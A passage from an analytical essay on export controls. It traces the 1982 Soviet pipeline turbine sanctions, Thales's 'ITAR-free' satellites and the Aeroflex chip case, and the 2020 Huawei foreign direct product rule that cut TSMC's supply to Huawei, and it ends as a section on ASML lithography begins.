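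Britain relied on its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which let ministers prevent companies in Britain from complying with foreign trade rules. On 2 August it ordered John Brown and three subsidiaries of American companies to fulfil their contracts, and it added two more subsidiaries in September. The order was a relief to John Brown. Breaking the contract could ruin the company, but so could defying Washington. All its turbines used GE components, and losing them could force it to cancel two years of orders from other customers. Its managers thought an order from London might at least let them claim damages from the British government.

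West Germany's government said it had no power to order AEG-Kanis to complete or abandon the contract, but welcomed its completion. The economics minister had said in January that the government's promise not to undermine the American sanctions applied only to new contracts and to those with an American prime contractor, so it did not cover the turbines. In July a group of German banks signed a government-guaranteed credit of $1.13 billion for German equipment.

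Italy was the most hesitant. Its foreign ministry announced on 24 July that companies would honour the contracts, but its diplomats later assured American officials that the government had not told Nuovo Pignone to disobey.

### The penalties

In late August the freighter Borodine left Le Havre with three compressors from Dresser France. The Commerce Department immediately barred Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a nationalised French contractor on the pipeline, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige hoped this would deter others. A Dresser executive said the restrictions "won't affect the pipeline order at all".

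Dresser had gone to court before the ship sailed. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the penalties, finding that the company had shown neither irreparable harm nor a reasonable chance of winning at trial. A second judge also refused, but ordered the Commerce Department to hold a hearing.

Within days, Baldrige and three other senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and the administration limited them to American oil and gas equipment and technology. It imposed these narrower penalties on Nuovo Pignone after the company shipped two compressors in early September, and then on John Brown. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) reported that a Soviet freighter had left Glasgow with six John Brown turbines, all with GE rotors. AEG-Kanis shipped two turbines, and on 5 October the administration penalised it and three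 other German companies. The threat of penalties had therefore failed to deter a company in each of the four countries, although the first penalty was a complete cut-off.

Opposition had also grown in Congress. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 29 September to end the ban, but an amendment allowed this only if the president certified that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour on the projects affected.

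The administration lifted the sanctions in November as part of an agreement with its allies. The agreement included measures on fair trade, transfers of advanced technology and credit for the Soviet Union, according to History Commons' description of a British government file. Deliveries then continued, and all 120 turbines had arrived by 1985. Imported turbines came to supply more than 80 percent of the power on the export line.

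### The Soviet replacement

The Soviet Union also responded by building its own large turbines. It had tried to develop them throughout the 1970s without reaching regular production, partly because its gas ministry preferred imports. The CIA's *USSR* (1984) estimated that annual output of turbines between 10 and 25 megawatts rose from about 1,000 megawatts in 1981 to 2,100 in 1983. The plan for one 25-megawatt model rose from 14 machines over five years to 14 in 1983 alone. Soviet planners also used retired aircraft engines as pipeline turbines and diverted factories from serving power stations and the chemical industry.

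Soviet media claimed that engineers had designed and assembled the aircraft-engine version in six weeks. The CIA dismissed this as propaganda, because redesigning such an engine normally takes 12 to 18 months and setting up production takes another 12 to 18. Soviet engineers had begun in about 1979. A similar project begun when the ban started would have taken two to three years.

Quality took much longer to improve. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1988), the Soviet 25-megawatt turbine ran for an average of 526 hours before a failure forced it to shut down, although its designers had expected 3,000 hours. Western machines ran for thousands of hours. Soviet press reports indicated that more than 200 modifications had brought no substantial improvement. The CIA blamed rushed production, which had started before engineers finished testing the prototypes. It expected breakdowns to cause winter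 gas shortages in some Soviet regions by 1990, but thought the export line would be safe because most of its turbines were Western.

The Soviet Union also depended on an American supplier for spare parts. It had 242 American-designed turbines in service, and could not make some of the parts that wear out in the hottest sections. But it usually bought enough parts for several years, so a supply cut might have no effect for a year or more. The sanctions ended before then. CIA analysts found no evidence that a shortage had hampered the pipelines, though some maintenance had probably slipped.

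### Alsthom's licence or the governments' orders

The CIA's figures allow a rough comparison of Alsthom's licence with the governments' support for defiance. The agency thought that most of the companies would have obeyed the ban if their governments had stayed out of it. That included Alsthom, which valued its 20-year relationship with GE far more than a contract worth less than 3 percent of its sales. The exception was John Brown, which the CIA expected to ship its six turbines anyway. The table shows how many rotor sets the pipeline could then have received, early on, in each case:

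| | Alsthom can make rotors | No licensed maker in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Governments back defiance | About 60 | About 20 |
| Governments stay out | About 6 | About 6 |

The French licence triples the number of rotors with government backing and adds nothing without it. Government backing raises the number even without Alsthom's licence, though only to the stock already in Europe. On these figures, the governments' orders did more than the substitute source did to defeat the ban, because they made that source usable.

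The comparison rests on the CIA's guess about what companies would have done, and it covers only the first rotors. Over several years the licence would have mattered less. French officials were ready to develop a separate turbine with the Soviet Union as an alternative to ordering Alsthom to proceed, and Rolls-Royce had its own technology. Alsthom therefore mainly saved time. It also let the French government answer the ban at once by giving an order to a company it largely controlled.

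The Soviet Union would probably have finished the pipeline even if every European government had cooperated with Washington. A similar embargo in 1962 covered steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany barred three steel companies from fulfilling their contracts, but Britain, Italy, Japan and Sweden kept selling. The Soviet Union went from making no pipe of the required size in 1961 to making 600,000 tons in 1965, and it finished the line slightly late. Full cooperation in 1982 would have harmed it much more, since the export line would have had to run on the turbines that kept breaking down at home.

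The dispute has become a precedent in the debate over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would use the FDPR against Dutch and Japanese toolmakers if their governments did not match American controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) argues that the cases differ. Reagan consulted his allies little, while Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years. Both countries have also implicitly accepted some American jurisdiction over chipmaking machines, although the Dutch government opposes the bill's reach. ChinaTalk adds that European leaders saw the pipeline as a vital national interest because it reduced their dependence on OPEC oil, while a ban on machine sales to China would threaten only particular companies. This overstates the difference, because particular companies were also a large part of the European case in 1982. The CIA estimated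 that several tens of thousands of jobs were at stake across four countries, concentrated in depressed industries and regions, and the governments still defied Washington.

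## Satellites built without American parts, 1999–2014

The European companies in the pipeline dispute kept their American rotors and relied on their governments for protection. When the United States tightened its controls on satellites in 1999, a French company instead tried to build satellites without American parts. It sold the resulting satellites for more than a decade, but the attempt shows how hard it is to remove every American link.

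The controls came from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. ITAR is separate from the FDPR. It covers American parts inside foreign products, but generally does not cover a foreign part merely because someone made it with American tools. Like the strictest versions of the Commerce Department's rules, it sets no minimum share of American content, so a foreign satellite containing one listed American part needs the State Department's permission to go to another country, however little the part cost. Permission was not available for China, because US law bars munitions sales there.

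### How satellites became munitions

The State Department had licensed satellite exports for most of the time since 1976. In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's looser rules. Around the same time, two Chinese Long March rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. Engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate, without a licence to share what they knew about rockets. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause of one failure, which worried Congress because rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology.

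Congress put all satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), no other country with a space industry controlled every part modified for a commercial satellite. The United States was also the only one to control the re-export of foreign satellites because of the parts inside them.

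### Alcatel's alternative

APT Satellite, a Hong Kong operator, had ordered the Apstar V satellite from Loral, but problems with the US export licence kept it on the ground. SpaceDaily's *APT Selects Alcatel For New Bird* (2001) reported that APT signed a $118 million contract for a substitute with Alcatel Space of France in December 2001. Alcatel would build it on the Spacebus 4000, a standard satellite body that it adapted for each customer. In April 2005 China launched Apstar VI, apparently the Alcatel satellite under a new name.

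Alcatel's space business, which later became Thales Alenia Space, kept selling "ITAR-free" satellites. ChinaSatcom ordered Chinasat 6B in December 2005, and a Long March rocket launched it in July 2007. Long March rockets also launched Chinasat 9 and, in October 2011, W3C for the French operator Eutelsat, so the satellites also attracted a Western customer that wanted a Chinese rocket. In all, SpaceNews counted about half a dozen Thales satellites and electronics payloads launched on Long March rockets.

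The company said little about which parts it had replaced. The clearest example of European substitution is the SED-26 star tracker, a camera that works out which way a satellite is pointing from the positions of the stars. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a year-long European Space Agency study of ITAR's effects led to a redesign of the tracker without American components. French components took over detecting and correcting errors in its data. American companies also told the laboratory's researchers that the agency had directed European firms to find non-American suppliers and had paid to develop competing products.

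The cost of the switch is hard to determine. APT paid €128.5 million, or about $188 million, for Apstar 7 in 2009, but that satellite differed from the one it had bought in 2001, so comparing their prices does not show how much avoiding American parts cost. Performance seems to have been adequate for ordinary commercial service. Apstar 7 had 56 transponders, the units that receive and rebroadcast signals, and an expected life of at least 15 years. The buyers could also use Chinese rockets, which were off limits to satellites subject to ITAR.

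Alcatel sold a substitute less than three years after the law changed, and one was in orbit after about six years. But Alcatel had not removed all the American parts.

### The chips from New York

"ITAR-free" meant that the satellites had no parts on the US munitions list. Thales still bought American parts that the suppliers had classified as commercial, which put those parts under the Commerce Department's rules. Some press reports wrongly described the satellites as having no American components.

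The State Department began investigating the satellites' parts in 2008. One supplier, Aeroflex of Plainview, New York, made electronics that could withstand radiation in space. In October 2009 Aeroflex disclosed that it had shipped 100 custom chips to France between 2001 and 2003 for the Spacebus 4000. Satellites containing them were later launched from China. The State Department charged Aeroflex with 158 violations over these and other exports. It argued that the chips had harmed national security by giving China a more reliable satellite, which suggests that a version without American chips might have performed worse.

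Aeroflex settled in 2013 for $8 million, with half suspended to reflect what it had spent on compliance. The company had relied on Commerce Department guidance, although only the State Department could decide whether a part was a munition. The State Department had once ruled that a particular Aeroflex chip fell under ITAR, but Aeroflex did not apply the same reasoning to similar chips. Export Law Blog, a site for trade lawyers, thought the government had a good case on the chips programmed for the Spacebus. For most of the others, it found no clear evidence that Aeroflex had designed them for space.

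For years Thales had claimed that the US government kept adding ordinary components to the munitions list to stop sales to China, and European Space Agency officials had made a similar complaint. In August 2013, however, Thales announced that its American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000. According to the company's statement, which SpaceNews published, the State Department had found that any violations were the suppliers' fault. Thales had required its suppliers to certify which rules applied to each part, and it was not punished because it had relied on their answers.

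Thales had already ended the product line. US rules had stopped it from sending a satellite for Turkmenistan to China for launch, so the company booked a SpaceX Falcon 9. To keep the option of launching from China, Thales would have had to make a long-term investment in replacing the remaining American parts. SpaceX was advertising launches at about $60 million, which gave Thales and its customers less reason to pay for those replacements.

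As with the fifty links discussed earlier, replacing most of the parts was not enough. Washington can enforce such a rule without punishing the foreign manufacturer. In this case it fined a supplier in New York, and Thales stopped describing versions of the Spacebus 4000 as "unrestricted".

### The fall in American market share

American companies lost much of the world satellite market after 1999, and their trade associations blamed ITAR. The Air Force Research Laboratory's study, which used a survey by BIS, compared the periods before and after the change in the law:

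| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Those launched to geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Orders for geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, seemed to react even faster. *A Strangled Industry* (Mowry, 2000) reported that American companies won 75 percent of the commercial contracts from 1995 to 1999 but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. Seven months is a poor guide because there are few contracts and companies keep some of them secret. *European Satellite Builders Beat US Rivals* (Via Satellite, 2001) noted that three unannounced orders at Lockheed Martin would have put the United States back in front for the year.

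The size of the fall also differs across the three measures in the table. The American share of all communications satellites fell by 19 points, but the American share of geostationary ones fell by only 10. Part of the difference comes from Iridium and Globalstar, which launched large groups of mostly American-built satellites into low orbits in the late 1990s. The end of those launches would have reduced the American share under any export law.

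The timing of the decline does not fit the case against ITAR well. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) notes that satellites often take at least three years from order to launch. Customers would therefore have ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the law changed, yet six of the ten points lost in geostationary launches were lost by 2001. This dating is approximate, since Chinasat 6B took just 19 months and the new rule could also delay satellites already on order, as it did with Apstar V. Still, much of the decline seems to have begun under the looser rules.

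Hoffner names other causes too. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999. In the telecommunications bust that followed, Globalstar also went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. European governments wanted their own space industries in any case. The Air Force study found that European manufacturers had introduced three new satellite bodies in five years, while American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999. It attributed this partly to direct government investment in Europe's commercial satellite makers.

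### How much the rule explains

Companies in the Air Force study reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006, or about $588 million a year. World satellite manufacturing revenue averaged about $10.2 billion a year from 2002 to 2006. Even if every lost sale had been a satellite, the losses would have equaled about 6 percent of the world market, compared with a 21-percentage-point fall in the American share of revenue. The true loss could be larger, because the figure leaves out sales that companies never tried to make, or smaller, because the companies reporting it had an interest in looser rules.

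The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, estimated a much larger loss of $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009 (SpaceWar, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*, 2012). That is about $1.9 billion a year, or 19 percent of the average annual world market in 2002–2006. If the estimate were right, export controls would account for nearly the whole fall in market share, which is implausible given the evidence on timing.

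The ITAR-free satellites were a small part of the market. If six of them had each sold for as much as Apstar 7, they would have brought in about $1.1 billion over a decade, or roughly 1 percent of world satellite revenue. The rule's effect on Chinese buyers was far clearer than its effect on the world market. According to The Space Review, an online magazine, Chinese operators stopped choosing satellites subject to US export rules and bought European ones.

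Outside China, licensing delays did more harm than refusals. The State Department denied less than 1 percent of the applications in the Air Force study's survey. But companies could not start technical discussions with a customer until the department approved an agreement to share technical information, and the average approval time rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

Hoffner's strongest evidence against the ITAR explanation is that the American share of revenue recovered to 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list, so the rule did not cause a permanent decline. However, the revenue figures include government satellites, many of which American agencies would have bought at home anyway, so they are a weak measure of what foreign customers thought of American products. Hoffner also treats the disappearance of ITAR-free satellites by 2014 as a sign that they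 mattered little. But the State Department's investigation was a major cause of their disappearance, which therefore does not show whether customers still wanted them.

Market share figures for finished satellites also leave out the parts suppliers, which are most exposed when foreign satellite makers design out American parts. In the Air Force study, 44 percent of subcontractors reported an effect from ITAR-free products, compared with 31 percent of the companies that sold finished satellites, launches and services. The cost of complying with export controls equalled nearly 8 percent of foreign sales for the smallest suppliers and about 1 percent for the largest companies. One small supplier was leaving the space business, partly because some foreign customers refused to buy equipment that needed an ITAR licence. In a later BIS survey, published in 2014, 257 respondents said US rules had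 encouraged foreign organisations to design out or avoid American space products.

Yet suppliers' exports grew over the same period. Subcontractors' foreign sales rose from just under $0.5 billion in 2003 to $1 billion in 2006, though much of the increase came from defence sales. The smallest suppliers' exports rose from about $80 million to $123 million. Foreign customers were designing out some American parts while buying more of others, and the surveys can't show how much more they would have bought without ITAR.

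### Back to the Commerce Department

In their 2012 assessment, the Departments of Defense and State recommended moving most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's rules. They found that these items were no longer critical to American military superiority and that other countries sold equivalents. Strict controls would not stop foreign space programmes, and foreign companies were responding by avoiding American suppliers. This also deprived the government of information from licence applications.

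The controls also took up officials' time for little benefit. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 allied and partner countries, and approved 95.7 percent of them without adding conditions.

Congress returned the decision to the president in a law signed in January 2013, and most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department's control list in 2014. For most destinations, foreign satellites were now subject to the ordinary 25 percent limit on American content. Wolf, the Commerce Department official who presented the changes to the industry, said thousands of types of parts had also moved. A satellite no longer came under ITAR just because it contained certain parts that stayed on the munitions list.

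The government kept the limit at zero for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The two departments gave the example of a European satellite with a single American connector specially designed for satellites, which would still need a licence to go to China and would almost certainly be refused one.

Hoffner argues that the zero limit for China made the reform politically possible, because members of Congress could support looser rules without appearing to help China's space programme. He also suggests that falling government space budgets gave officials a reason to help the industry sell more abroad.

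The change gave satellite makers much less reason to avoid American parts for most of their customers. It did not make it easier to sell to China, the main market for ITAR-free satellites. To return to that market, Thales would still have had to replace its remaining American parts, including the radiation-resistant chips.

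## Huawei, TSMC and American factory tools, 2019–2020

A determined investigator could find the American parts inside Thales's satellites. In 2020 BIS went further and controlled chips that might contain nothing American, because a Taiwanese factory had used American machines to help make them. The target was Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had to choose between supplying Huawei and using American machines. TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs.

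BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, citing an indictment that accused the company of breaking American laws and deceiving investigators. American companies could no longer sell to Huawei without a licence. Foreign companies needed one only if their products contained more than 25 percent controlled American content, and most foreign chips contained much less.

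A week later, TSMC announced that it would keep supplying HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, for the rest of the year (Patterson, 2019, *TSMC to Keep Supplying Chips to Huawei*). India TV, citing the Nikkei Asian Review, reported that TSMC's chips for Huawei fell below the 25 percent limit. TSMC also pointed out that the restrictions covered materials and intellectual property but not chipmaking equipment, according to MobyGeek's *This Contract Chipmaker Said It Would Keep Supporting Huawei*. BIS extended the restrictions to chipmaking equipment a year later.

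### Phones without American chips

Huawei introduced the Mate 30 phone in September 2019, four months after the listing. The bank UBS and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Japanese laboratory, took one apart and found no American parts, according to Telecompaper's *Huawei's Mate 30 smartphone contains no US parts* (2019). HiSilicon had replaced the power amplifiers that Huawei used to buy from the American companies Qorvo or Skyworks. Trusted Reviews reported that Huawei had also dropped an audio amplifier from Cirrus Logic of Texas, and that a second phone, the Y9 Prime, had no American parts either.

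Nikkei's teardown figures, which Min quoted on the fan site Huawei Update, still include some American parts. These made up 1 percent of the value of the phone's components, down from about 11 percent in the older Mate 20 Pro, while the Chinese share rose from about 25 percent to 42 percent. The Mate 20 Pro is a 4G model, so some of the change may come from the move to 5G.

Four months is too short to redesign a phone from scratch, and Huawei had started before the listing. Asia Times, citing Nikkei, reported that 20 Huawei engineers arrived at a Chinese chip-packaging company in early 2019 to upgrade its plant. Huawei also promised suppliers that it would use up to 80 percent of their capacity for two years.

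The phone still depended on Taiwan. Its processor, the Kirin 990, came from HiSilicon's designers but from TSMC's factories.

### Estimates of American content in TSMC's chips

In late 2019, US officials were considering cutting the limit on American content for sales to Huawei from 25 to 10 percent. Gizchina's *TSMC can still supply Huawei 7nm chips* relayed Taiwanese reports that TSMC had internally assessed American technology at less than 10 percent for its 7-nanometre process but expected trouble with the older 14-nanometre process, which fits fewer transistors onto a chip. Huawei Update put the shares at 9 percent for 7 nanometres and 15 percent for 14.

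These numbers are second-hand, and TSMC declined to answer what it called speculative questions. Clarke's *TSMC says not fazed by lowering of 'dual-use' threshold* reported that TSMC said on its January 2020 results call that it would follow any new limit and check its exports "product-by-product".

If the estimates were roughly right, a 10 percent limit would have stopped the older chips and let the best ones through. Huawei was already preparing for such a limit. HiSilicon was moving designs to 7 and 5 nanometres, according to Gizchina. It had also ordered 14-nanometre chips from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, according to PhoneArena's *Proposed U.S. rule change forces Huawei to make a shift*. SMIC had begun making 14-nanometre chips only in the third quarter of 2019.

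The content figures were low partly because the de minimis rule does not count factory equipment. An American etching machine may process Huawei's wafers for ten years and add nothing to the chips' American content, because no part of the machine ends up in them.

The Pentagon blocked the 10 percent plan in January 2020 because it would harm American technology companies, then reportedly withdrew its objection. By February the Commerce Department was drafting a rule about factory equipment instead. Asia Times doubted that the rule would work because the most advanced lithography machines came only from ASML of the Netherlands, so chips that TSMC made with Dutch equipment would presumably escape American control. But a wafer also passes through hundreds of other machines, and many of those were American.

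### May 2020: chips that Huawei designed

The first Huawei version of the FDPR took effect on 15 May 2020. BIS's guidance, *General Prohibition No. 3*, reduced the part about factories to four questions. A foreign company needed a licence if it answered yes to all of them:

1. Does the company know that the item is destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate?
2. Is the factory outside the United States?
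3. Is the factory, or a piece of equipment essential to making the item, a direct product of listed American technology or software?
4. Is the item a direct product of technology or software that Huawei produced or developed?

A Kirin processor made by TSMC would have met all four of the rule's conditions: HiSilicon had ordered the chip and designed it, the fab was in Taiwan, and the fab used American machines. Machines from non-American makers could also count. ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* gave the example of a Taiwanese fab with a Chinese machine whose maker had used American technology to build it. If the machine was essential to production, the fab's chips for Huawei needed a licence.

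A separate part of the rule covered software. The example in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) is a chip design that a listed Huawei company creates with American design software. The rule could therefore reach Huawei through both the software its own engineers used and the American tools in the foundry.

BIS let chips already in production on 15 May go to Huawei without a licence if they shipped by 14 September.

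The rule did not cover chips that another company had designed without Huawei's involvement, even if the manufacturer used American machines. ArentFox Schiff described such a chip from Taiwan, which Huawei could still buy as a standard catalogue product.

In comments to BIS that July, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), which represents American chip companies, pointed out other weaknesses in the rule. A chip often goes from the foundry to a packaging company and then to a phone assembly factory without passing through Huawei, so it might not be "destined to" Huawei. The immediate product of Huawei's design file is arguably the layout for a mask, the template that prints a circuit onto a wafer, rather than the chip. Dozens of steps separate the mask from a finished chip, and most of them use the foundry's own technology.

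### August 2020: any chip for Huawei

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the condition about Huawei's designs, so that the rule covered chips from a factory with American tools "no matter from whose design". It also replaced the vague destination test with a list of roles that Huawei might play in the sale.

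| | May 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose design | Huawei's | Anyone's |
| Link to Huawei | The seller knows the item is destined for Huawei | Huawei buys, receives or uses the item, or the item goes into something Huawei makes, buys or orders |
| Catalogue chips from other companies | Outside the rule | Covered |
| Exempt until 14 September 2020 | Chips in production before 15 May | Chips in production before 17 August |

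The Semiconductor Industry Association had asked what made a machine "essential", since a fab uses hundreds of tools and some matter more than others. BIS answered that equipment of the listed types counts if a company uses it at any stage of production, including inspection, testing and quality assurance. A fab therefore couldn't escape the rule by replacing its main American machines and keeping the minor ones.

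BIS also refused to exempt older technology. An association had proposed exempting chips made on 28-, 65- and 130-nanometre processes, such as radio amplifiers, which it considered much less important to security. BIS wanted to review every sale. It would normally refuse licences, but would consider items case by case if they could support only equipment below the 5G level.

These changes partly answered another of the industry's complaints. Under the May rule, Huawei could buy catalogue chips from foreign companies, while American companies needed licences to sell it similar ones. The association cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that buyers could replace more than 73 percent of American chips with foreign ones already on the market. After August, those foreign chips were also off limits to Huawei if they came from fabs with American tools. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms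 Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*, that included every other foundry that might have replaced TSMC. The 73 percent estimate covered only the chips, while the control now also depended on the tools used to make them.

### What a line without American tools would have required

According to Counterpoint Research, the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, together held more than 40 percent of the world market in 2019, and most of TSMC's equipment came from American companies. If all machines did the same job and the elasticity of substitution were 2, losing 40 percent of supply would raise costs by 67 percent, which a rich customer might accept.

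Applied Materials is best known for deposition tools, Lam Research for etchers, and KLA for machines that measure wafers and look for defects. A chip factory needs all of these kinds of machine, just as a single machine can need both valves and power generators. How far a factory can do without American tools therefore depends on the kind that is hardest to replace.

TSMC would first have needed a non-American machine for every step. Some steps had an obvious alternative, since Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make etchers and deposition tools, but KLA's inspection machines were harder to replace. TSMC would then have had to check that none of the substitutes was itself a direct product of listed American technology, which even a Japanese supplier might struggle to determine for its own designs. Testing equipment, including that of the companies that package the chips, would have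 had to meet the same requirements.

Replacing many machines at once would have meant redeveloping much of the manufacturing process, because engineers adjust each step to its machine and to the steps before and after it. Customers would also have had to approve chips from the new line, and Huawei would still have needed design software without an American link.

No foundry could have replaced its American tools in the four months before the September deadline. It is less clear whether TSMC could have done so in five years, but it had little reason to try. Saleem's *TSMC's Semiconductors Ending up in Chinese Missile Guidance Systems Aimed at Taiwan* cites a Credit Suisse estimate that Huawei provided about 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2019. AnandTech gives 23 percent for all of 2019 and calls Huawei the largest customer. That figure may belong to Apple, since Silicon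 Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020) ranks Huawei second behind Apple.

Suppose that a cut-off from American machines, spare parts and servicing would eventually have cost TSMC all its revenue. Defying the rule would then have paid only if the chance of a cut-off was below Huawei's share of that revenue, whether 10 or 23 percent. Both thresholds are probably too high, because other customers could take Huawei's place on the production line. Clarke expected rival phone makers to fill the gap in the market and bring their orders to TSMC. TSMC had said in 2019 that a loss for one client could be a gain for another.

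Removing the American tools would have been an even worse choice, since it would have taken years of work to keep one customer that BIS could cut off in another way. BIS had rewritten its first attempt at the rule in only three months. Taiwan later put Huawei and SMIC on its own blacklist, so even a line without American tools might not have been allowed to supply them. TrendForce found that the blacklisting had little effect on Taiwanese suppliers, most of which had stopped selling to the two companies or distanced themselves years earlier.

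### The last shipments and the stockpile

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei within days of the May rule, according to Silicon Republic, and filled earlier ones until the deadline. TSMC dates the end of its shipments to 15 September 2020 in a later annual report.

Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019, more than Apple, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. could stop TSMC from shipping Huawei's 5G modem chips*. In November 2020 it sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, because it could no longer get enough components for its phones. Its total revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because of the sale.

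Huawei's stockpiled chips lasted much longer in products that sold in small numbers. The research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei laptop, the Qingyun L540, contained a 5-nanometre processor that TSMC had made in 2020. Taipei Times (2024) reported this more than three years after the cut-off, and noted that the discovery ended speculation about a Chinese breakthrough. According to DIGITIMES, a teardown in 2025 suggested that Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor might also use TSMC's 5-nanometre process. If so, the chips either came from the old stock or reached Huawei through another company.

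Huawei's stockpile delayed the effect of the cut-off, as the Soviet stock of turbine parts would have done, but BIS partly chose this delay by allowing a four-month transition. The transition spared foundries from scrapping half-finished wafers, and it let Huawei take a last delivery of the most advanced chips it could buy.

Huawei's revenue had returned to about $100 billion by the time of the Taipei Times report. Because Huawei also sells network equipment and other products, the recovery shows that the company survived the cut-off but not that it had replaced TSMC.

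### SMIC's chips for Huawei

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Three years earlier, the most advanced process SMIC was known to sell was 14 nanometres.

The August 2020 rule covers these chips. SMIC's fabs also use American machines, and AnandTech noted in 2020 that in theory even SMIC could not supply Huawei. SMIC could not have replaced those machines with Chinese ones by 2023. As late as 2025, Chinese toolmakers lacked a complete set of machines precise enough for commercial production at 16 nanometres, according to TrendForce, and no Chinese company was known to offer suitable lithography machines. SMIC made the processor with foreign equipment it already owned, and without the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which the Netherlands had withheld at Washington's request.

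TSMC and SMIC responded in opposite ways to the same rule, though both relied on the same American tools. The penalty that worked on TSMC became much less effective against SMIC after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. The United States can still deny SMIC new machines, spare parts and servicing, which limits how much it can expand and how long its old machines run well.

The Huawei rule also depends on what the seller knows. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC halted shipments to the customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities. GZERO Media identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The US government then ordered TSMC to stop supplying all Chinese customers with chips of 7 nanometres or smaller that could power AI models, starting on 11 November.

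A teardown by TechInsights found a 7-nanometre TSMC chip in a Huawei AI accelerator, a processor for training and running AI models. Shen drew the inference stated in the title of *TSMC chips in Huawei AI accelerator cast doubt on SMIC's capabilities*. Huawei would have had less need for TSMC's chips if it could get enough good ones from SMIC. The 2023 phone shows that SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, but the accelerator suggests that for a time it could not make enough of them, or could not make them well enough.

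SMIC's process has since improved. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses SMIC's N+3 process, which DIGITIMES describes as 7-nanometre class. By that classification, SMIC has yet to match the 5-nanometre process that TSMC was using for Huawei in 2020. A teardown in July 2026 showed that SMIC was still fitting more transistors into the same area, but that a gap in efficiency remained. A teardown can't show how many chips a factory makes or discards, so the volume of SMIC's production for Huawei is much less certain than its technology.

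### The warning of July 2020

The Semiconductor Industry Association accepted that foreign chipmakers would find it hard to replace American design software and tools in the short term, but it worried about the long term. Because the rule applied only to chips made with American tools, a foreign fab that wanted to avoid it would buy from foreign suppliers, or pay to develop substitutes where none existed. American toolmakers would then lose revenue that funded the research keeping them ahead. ArentFox Schiff had already asked in May what would stop foreign companies from removing American equipment from some or all of their factories.

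So far, no major fab outside China is known to have removed American technology from its supply chain. In 2025, TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix still needed American permission to supply equipment and materials to their own factories in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was withdrawing TSMC's standing waiver for these shipments. The waiver would have had little value to TSMC if its supplies had no American links.

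This evidence is indirect because fabs rarely publish lists of their machines, and some may have quietly given Japanese or European suppliers a larger share of new orders. The association was also describing a long process, and price studies suggest buyers may take seven to ten years to adjust fully.

A weaker point in the industry's reasoning was the assumption that a fab would pay to be free of American rules. Replacing only some of its American tools frees none of the fab's chips from those rules, and few customers outside China have a reason to pay extra for chips from a production line with no American tools. By contrast, each substitute for an American chip in Huawei's Mate 30 reduced the phone's American content and made it less vulnerable to the 2019 restrictions.

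Chinese fabs had much more reason to change suppliers, because they stood to lose access to the machines themselves, and they have been the main buyers of substitutes from Chinese toolmakers. The incentive may now be spreading to foreign-owned factories in China. TSMC's fab in Nanjing could try to manage without American equipment by installing Chinese tools for cleaning, deposition and etching, though TrendForce doubted that this would work. If TSMC wound down production there instead, TrendForce expected customers to move orders to Chinese foundries, including SMIC.

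## ASML's lithography machines and their Californian light source

TSMC could not operate without American machines in 2020, but the machines that print its circuits come from ASML, a Dutch company. No American company sells anything comparable. The US government can control these machines through the American parts inside them, above all the light source, or through the Dutch government, which licenses their export. Chinese fabs also depend on ASML after buying the machines, which need constant servicing.

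Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller, because only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines. ASML ships all machines of the most advanced type and about 90 percent of the next most advanced, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

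### Printing with light

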